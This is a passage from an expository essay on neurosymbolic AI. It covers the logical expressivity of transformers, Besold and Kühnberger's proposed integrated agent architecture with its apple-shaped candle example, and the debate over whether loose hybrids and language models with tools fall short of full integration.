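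This theorem belongs to the program's last stage. It gives a way to build a network from a formula, but not a way to read a formula off the weights of a trained network. In *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks*, Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto (2023) give translations in both directions between logic programs and networks that may contain loops and that use rounded numbers, as real computers do. The programs consist of rules such as "X becomes true if Y is true and Z is false", which are all applied at once at each step.

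They also calculate the overhead in the kind of detail that Besold and Kühnberger had found missing. For a fixed number format and fixed types of unit, the size of the rule program grows in proportion to the number of units and connections in the network. When a program is translated into a network, the size of the network grows in proportion to the size of the program. The number of rule steps needed to imitate one step of the network grows only with the logarithm of the largest number of connections at any unit. These results make the overhead an unlikely explanation for the practical differences, at least for these systems.

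Even an exact translation can leave the network completely opaque, though, because the rules describe individual bits of the network's numbers. For a network that recognises dogs, it would produce a vast list of rules about bits and no rule about dogs. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) give a related warning in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*: any network can count as representing any knowledge unless the logic has some principled connection to the data.

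### Transformers, with and without working

The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has a fixed number of layers. If it has to answer at once, it does the same number of rounds of computation however long the question is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes how Chiang and colleagues used an extension of first-order logic to bound what such a transformer can do. It can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve if their gates can take majority votes. In descriptive complexity, this class corresponds exactly to first-order logic with the added phrase "for most positions" and a way to read the binary digits of a number.

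William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a logic with such majority statements can express anything a transformer computes in one pass, if the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only slowly with input length. D'Avila Garcez and Odense list this as an equivalence, but Merrill and Sabharwal proved the translation only from transformers to logic. In a second paper, they let the transformer write down intermediate steps before answering. This adds little if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the number of steps is proportional to the input length, the transformer can recognise any pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check. With a polynomial number of steps, and under some assumptions about its design, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

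These results explain part of the mismatch that Besold and Kühnberger described. The Invariance Thesis compares machines that can run for as long as a problem requires. It applies to a transformer only when the transformer can take enough steps, so one that must answer at once can fail at long chains of reasoning without contradicting the thesis. Here the difference in ability comes from the number of steps, not from whether a method is neural or symbolic.

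In 2025 Li and Cotterell showed that a simpler transformer has exactly the same expressive power as a small part of temporal logic that can express "at some earlier point". In this transformer, numbers have fixed precision, each position can attend only to earlier ones, and nothing marks a position's place in the sequence. The full logic also has "since", and *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) confirms that the smaller logic is strictly weaker.

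For example, De Penning's system for learner drivers had a rule about approaching an intersection that contained an "ever since". Over a long drive, that rule may have to switch on and off any number of times. De Penning's network can do this because the unit for the rule feeds back into itself. The simple transformer cannot, because whatever enters its memory stays there, so it can pass through only a limited series of states and never return to an earlier one. The theorem does not cover commercial transformers, because they mark positions.

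Small details of the arithmetic can also matter. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) matches another type of transformer with a logic and a class of automata, using the fact that computers round very small numbers to zero.

### How many examples a network needs

The newest work addresses learning, which the 2015 program left out. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) ask how many training strings a simple transformer needs, and how long those strings must be, before it handles longer ones correctly. They imagine a teacher transformer that defines the task and labels random strings, and a student transformer that learns from them.

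Their argument depends on Li and Cotterell's match with temporal logic. They write the statement that the student and teacher disagree on some string as a formula in that logic, then turn the formula into an automaton, a machine that moves from state to state as it reads a string. Because the logic is so simple, the automaton can never return to a state it has left, so the number of moves between states has an upper limit, C. If the student and teacher agree on every string of up to C letters, they agree on all strings.

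A real training set contains only some of those strings. Henry and colleagues show that the number of examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy is proportional to 1/a, where a is the probability of at least C successes in K independent tries. K is the maximum length of the training strings, and the chance of success on each try is one divided by the number of letters in the alphabet.

Suppose the alphabet has two letters and C is 20. With training strings of up to 20 letters, a is 1 in 2^20, so the guarantee requires about a million times some base number of examples. With strings of up to 40 letters, a is about 0.56, and the guarantee requires less than twice the base number. The requirement falls because most of the longer strings take the automaton far enough to expose a disagreement, which short strings seldom do. Experiments on small artificial languages supported the prediction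 that longer examples can help far more than additional short ones.

The guarantee is far from covering real language models. It assumes that the student fits every training example perfectly, and it ignores how ordinary training gradually finds the weights. The general formulas for C also grow exponentially with features of the model or the alphabet, and a language model's "alphabet" contains tens of thousands of word fragments. Still, Henry and colleagues used a correspondence between a network and a logic to quantify what learning requires, which is not possible with Leitgeb's proof or the Invariance Thesis. To explain why networks learn some tasks better than symbolic systems, researchers would need comparable figures for programs that learn logical rules from the same examples.

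## Loose combination or full integration: the proposed agent architecture

Besold and Kühnberger rejected the simplest plan for combining the strengths of networks and logic programs, which is to run them side by side. They wrote that systems that loosely combine symbolic and subsymbolic modules "turned out to be insufficient for the purpose", and that researchers now agreed on the need for full integration. They cited two works in support: a 2005 survey by Sebastian Bader and Pascal Hitzler, and the ten-author paper that they had co-written. They didn't name a hybrid that had failed or a task that one couldn't do, and they ran no experiment of their own.

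Most of the further reasons they list are for wanting both kinds of processing, which a loose hybrid also has. Only one clearly requires the two levels to correspond. If researchers could translate the states of a brain-like network into symbols, they could better explain how activity in such a network produces reasoning. That explanation matters to a scientist who wants to understand the mind, but an engineer who only wants a capable machine might not need it.

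Their requirements for an agent show more clearly what they thought a loose hybrid lacks. When the agent plans to move from A to B, its motors should carry out the move. When it sees a chair, its concept "chair" should become active. And learning a new concept at the neural level "should somehow result in a new concept entry" in its symbolic knowledge. A loose hybrid can meet the first two requirements with fixed connections, which they accept as a starting point. It can't meet the third if its logic program has a fixed vocabulary. Their second research program was meant to find a method for adding these new entries.

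### Anchoring knowledge in interaction

The program came from the larger proposal they had written with four colleagues, among them the roboticist Alessandro Saffiotti and Alan Bundy, an expert on automated reasoning. In *Anchoring Knowledge in Interaction*, a paper for the 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence, Besold, Kühnberger and colleagues (2015) compare an agent's knowledge to a piece of music, which exists as sound, as a score, as harmony and as large-scale structure. A new melody changes the score but may not affect the larger structure. Similarly, a change at one level of the agent should spread only to the levels it affects. Some levels would correspond exactly, others only roughly and some not at all, so even this design would not be fully integrated.

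The proposed cycle runs as follows:

| Step | Input | Operation | Output | Proposed technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and acting | Sensor readings, including the effects of the agent's own movements | Find structure in the stream | Neural patterns | Conceptors, deep networks |
| Anchoring | Neural patterns | Tie patterns to objects and their properties | Pairs of patterns and objects | An extended form of robotic anchoring |
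| Lifting | Pairs of patterns and objects | Translate them into logic | Logical expressions | Restricted Boltzmann machines, conceptual spaces |
| Analogy and blending | Logical expressions and existing knowledge | Transfer knowledge and combine concepts | More knowledge, possibly inconsistent | Models of analogy-making |
| Repair | Inconsistent knowledge | Change the concepts or the language | Consistent knowledge | Bundy's reformation algorithm |
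| Feedback | Changed concepts | Reassign patterns to objects | Updated anchors | None specified |

Conceptors, which Herbert Jaeger proposed in 2014, control a recurrent network, one whose activity feeds back into itself. When an input pattern drives the network, its states form a cloud with a characteristic shape, and an ellipsoid around that cloud defines the pattern's conceptor. Once the network has stored the pattern, the conceptor can make it reproduce the pattern without the input by keeping the network's states within the ellipsoid. One network can switch between many patterns this way. Conceptors can also be combined with operations similar to "and", "or" and "not", which gives the system a little logical structure before it has any symbols.

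In robotics, an anchor is a record that links the symbol for an object to sensor data about it. A robot's anchor for "mug-2" might hold the label "mug", the mug's colour and its latest position, so the robot can recognise it as the same mug after somebody moves it. Besold and Kühnberger wanted to anchor general properties as well as objects, and to let the agent introduce symbols for new kinds of object.

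They describe lifting as the centrepiece. A restricted Boltzmann machine has one layer of units for data and another for hidden features, with connections only between the layers. It learns which values tend to occur together and can then estimate missing ones. De Penning's system for assessing learner drivers used a network of this kind, so the idea had a small precedent. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces represent a concept as a region in a space of qualities such as colour, size and sweetness. A measurement can fall inside the region for "apple", which links the word to numbers. Lifting would also draw on analogy. Because an agent's surroundings usually change gradually, a newly lifted concept should resemble some that the agent already has.

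Analogy-making identifies structure that two situations share. Blending combines two concepts into a third, as "houseboat" combines "house" and "boat". Both can produce errors, such as the conclusion that a houseboat has a cellar. Bundy's reformation algorithm is meant to fix them. It modifies unification, the matching operation that substitutes Ann for X in the grandparent rule. If a match leads to a contradiction, the algorithm searches for a change to the language that blocks the match, such as splitting one concept into two.

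The repaired concept then has to change how the agent perceives. This last step distinguishes full integration from a one-way chain of modules. But Besold and Kühnberger say only that the repair layer would send its changes down and that the anchoring layer would have to adapt.

### The apple-shaped candle

In their example from home care, a cognitively impaired person mistakes an apple-shaped candle for a fruit and tries to bite into it. A monitoring system can intervene if it has access to the fact that candles are not food. They chose a rare event because a system that learns only from records of behaviour would have few or no similar cases to learn from.

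Besold and Kühnberger describe the mistake, the fact about candles and the intervention, but don't trace the case through their architecture. As an illustration, it might go like this:

1. **Sensing:** A camera follows a round, red object from a shelf towards the person's mouth, and a network produces patterns for its shape, colour and path.
2. **Anchoring:** The system ties these patterns to a single object, object-7, and notes that it has a wick.
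3. **Lifting:** It forms the expressions "object-7 is a candle", "object-7 looks like an apple" and "the person is moving object-7 to their mouth".
4. **Analogy:** The scene resembles earlier meals, so the system infers that the person is about to eat object-7. It also transfers "edible" from apples to object-7.
5. **Repair:** "Edible" contradicts the stored fact that candles are not food. The system splits its concept of an apple into the fruit and things that merely look like it.
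6. **Feedback:** The anchoring layer now has to tell the two apart, so it starts checking round, red objects for a wick.

A loose hybrid is enough to warn the person. Its network outputs "candle" and "moving to mouth", and one rule, that candles are not food, triggers the warning. Integration helps later, when the repaired concept helps the system to recognise the next candle.

The case is harder if the network makes the same mistake as the person and labels the candle an apple. The loose hybrid then has no basis for correcting the label. Neither does an integrated system, unless it has other information that conflicts with the label, such as that somebody lit the object last night. But a loose hybrid can also use knowledge to correct perception, as researchers at Örebro University in Sweden, where Saffiotti worked, demonstrated in *Learning Actions to Improve the Perceptual Anchoring of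 Objects* (2017).

Their robot watched a person do kitchen tasks. One network sorted images of the objects into 1,000 categories, while a tracking program recorded how the objects moved. During one scene, the system lost track of a wooden spoon and created a new anchor for it, labelled "nematode" (a kind of worm). A second network inferred from the combined movements of the "spoon" and the "nematode" that somebody was stirring. ConceptNet, a large database of common-sense facts, connects stirring with wooden spoons but not with nematodes, so the researchers could use it to favour the "spoon" label. However, the correction didn't retrain the image network, so the same mistake could happen again. In the full cycle, the correction would also change how the system perceives objects.

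The experiment was small, and the researchers had to process the data by hand between tracking the objects and recognising the actions. Their best network classified 110 of 116 test movements correctly, or about 95%, but this figure is probably too high. The researchers made 1,152 samples by rotating 32 recordings in steps of 10 degrees, then divided them at random into training, validation and test sets. Nearly every test movement would therefore have had rotated copies in the training set.

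Vision-language models, which are networks trained on images and text together, also weaken the candle example. Besold and Kühnberger expected statistical learning to fail on rare events because there would be too few similar cases. A network that has learned from text that candles are made of wax, and that people don't eat wax, may not need a recording of anybody biting one. A current model would probably spot the danger in a clear picture. It is much harder to say whether it could watch a home for months without missing an emergency or raising constant false alarms, since these models sometimes report things that are not there. A logical rule about candles wouldn't solve that problem, because it only helps once the system has recognised the candle.

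The paper also describes a more ambitious version of the home-care system, which would simulate the user's perception and so "see through the user's eyes". It could then predict, for instance, that switching on a light would stop the user from mistaking a candle for an apple. To do this, the system must know both what the object is and what it looks like to this particular person. The main obstacle is the lack of an accurate model of one person's perception. Neither a loose hybrid nor an integrated architecture provides such a model by itself.

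### What researchers built

In 2015 the architecture was a diagram with a conceptual description. Besold and colleagues wrote in the conference paper that the program was "still mostly in its conception and planning phase". Besold and colleagues still called the architecture "envisioned" in the survey two years later. None of these texts reports a prototype or a test. The experiment at Örebro covered part of the cycle but didn't implement the program. *Symbolic Learning and Reasoning With Noisy Data for Probabilistic Anchoring* (2020) pursued the related goal of robots that learn from sensor data and also reason symbolically about objects.

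Lifting, the extraction of knowledge from networks, is the centrepiece of the architecture, but no method for it yet works on the largest networks. D'Avila Garcez, who helped to design the architecture, wrote ten years later in *Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that extraction is the field's main bottleneck and, for large language models, "a daunting task, if not impossible". He suggests extracting knowledge from small parts of a network during training instead.

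Meanwhile, looser combinations did well. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, reached the level of the world's best players by combining neural networks with a tree search. One network suggests promising moves, another estimates how good a position is, and the search uses both to look ahead. In the 2017 survey, Besold and colleagues praised it as "a prime example" of what combining connectionist and symbolic techniques can achieve. Yet AlphaGo is a loose hybrid, because the search uses the networks' outputs but its steps don't correspond to states inside them. Go is a single task, so AlphaGo's success can't refute a claim about human-level AI. Still, the survey's praise is in tension with the statement, two years earlier, that loose combinations had proved insufficient.

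Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2025), in *HARMONIC*, took the separation further in a robot architecture with two layers. The strategic layer holds explicit knowledge, makes plans and talks to people. The tactical layer controls movement and can interrupt a plan to avoid a collision. An interface carries commands down and processed sensor data up. In one demonstration, a mechanic tells the robot that an engine is overheating. The robot searches its knowledge for causes and suggests a blocked pipe or a faulty thermostat. When the mechanic requests a new thermostat, the robot asks for the details it lacks, then fetches the part. In the other demonstration, a ground vehicle and a drone search a simulated apartment for lost keys.

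Oruganti and colleagues regard the separation as an advantage, since they can reuse the same kind of reasoning layer on different robots and people can inspect its decisions. Full integration might make reuse harder, because a robot with a different body would have different sensor patterns, and changes in those patterns are supposed to spread upwards. But their system avoids the hardest part of the candle problem. The objects carry QR codes that link to their features, so the robot doesn't have to work out what a thermostat is from its appearance. People also have to enter much of the knowledge by hand, and the evaluation was qualitative, with no comparison against other systems. The demonstrations are evidence that separate layers can coordinate conversation, planning and movement, but not that they can form new concepts from raw perception.

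General-purpose language models can control robots too. In "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?", the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026) tested such models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. A model can therefore connect instructions to physical action, though not yet reliably, without a hand-designed match between its internal states and a logic. Besold and Kühnberger had in mind something broader than success at set tasks, an agent that keeps revising its concepts as it acts.

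### Does a network with tools count?

Many language models can now write a program, run it in a code interpreter and use the result. Some can also send a proof to a proof checker. In 2025 Gary Marcus argued that such tool use vindicates neurosymbolic AI. An interpreter is a symbolic system, because it follows explicit instructions and keeps track of variables exactly. On this argument, if a language model does better with an interpreter, the network alone lacked something that symbols supply. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a model may make a mistake while writing out thousands of moves, but a program of a few lines can list them all correctly.

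On the opposing reading, the interpreter is just a tool. The network determines when a program would help, writes it and evaluates the result, much as a person uses a calculator. The usefulness of calculators doesn't show that the human mind is missing a part. The interpreter is also ordinary software that existed long before language models, while the new ability, working out what to run on it, came from training the network.

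D'Avila Garcez takes a position between the two. He counts a language model combined with a system that executes the code it writes as neurosymbolic, but not a language model alone, even though it takes in and produces symbols and runs as a Python program. He also separates hybrid systems, such as a language model whose output a proof assistant checks, from neurosymbolic integration, in which symbolic knowledge shapes the network's structure or the measure of error that training reduces. He worries that agents that run code without a formal account of its meaning can have unintended consequences.

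Marcus's reading supports the 2015 claim that networks benefit from symbols. But a language model with an interpreter is a loose hybrid, because training the model further doesn't change the interpreter, and running a program doesn't by itself change the model's weights. The more such systems achieve, the weaker the 2015 claim that loose hybrids are insufficient. The opposing reading is worse for Besold and Kühnberger, because on that reading the achievements come from a network that nobody matched to a logic. Their claim largely survives only if hybrid systems are distinguished from integrated ones, since loose hybrids could succeed at many tasks and still fall short of what full integration would allow.

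D'Avila Garcez expects the difference to be in reliability and in the amount of data needed. In a network that reasons step by step, small errors accumulate. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right only about 37% of the time. Rules such as "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" can be chained any number of times without this loss. A rule can also apply beyond the examples that produced it. For example, a system might learn from pictures of block towers that if tower X is taller than Y and Y is taller than Z, then X is taller than Z, and then reuse the same rule to compare handwritten digits.

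He acknowledges that an extracted rule only approximates the network, and calls the closeness of the match "fidelity". Exact reasoning from a slightly wrong rule can still give a wrong answer every time. Exact reasoning also doesn't require full integration, since a separate logic program can apply an extracted rule. Integration has a distinct advantage only if putting the corrected rule back into the network helps it learn the next task from fewer examples. D'Avila Garcez predicts that repeating the cycle over many tasks will have this effect, but he doesn't directly compare this approach with a language model that uses tools.
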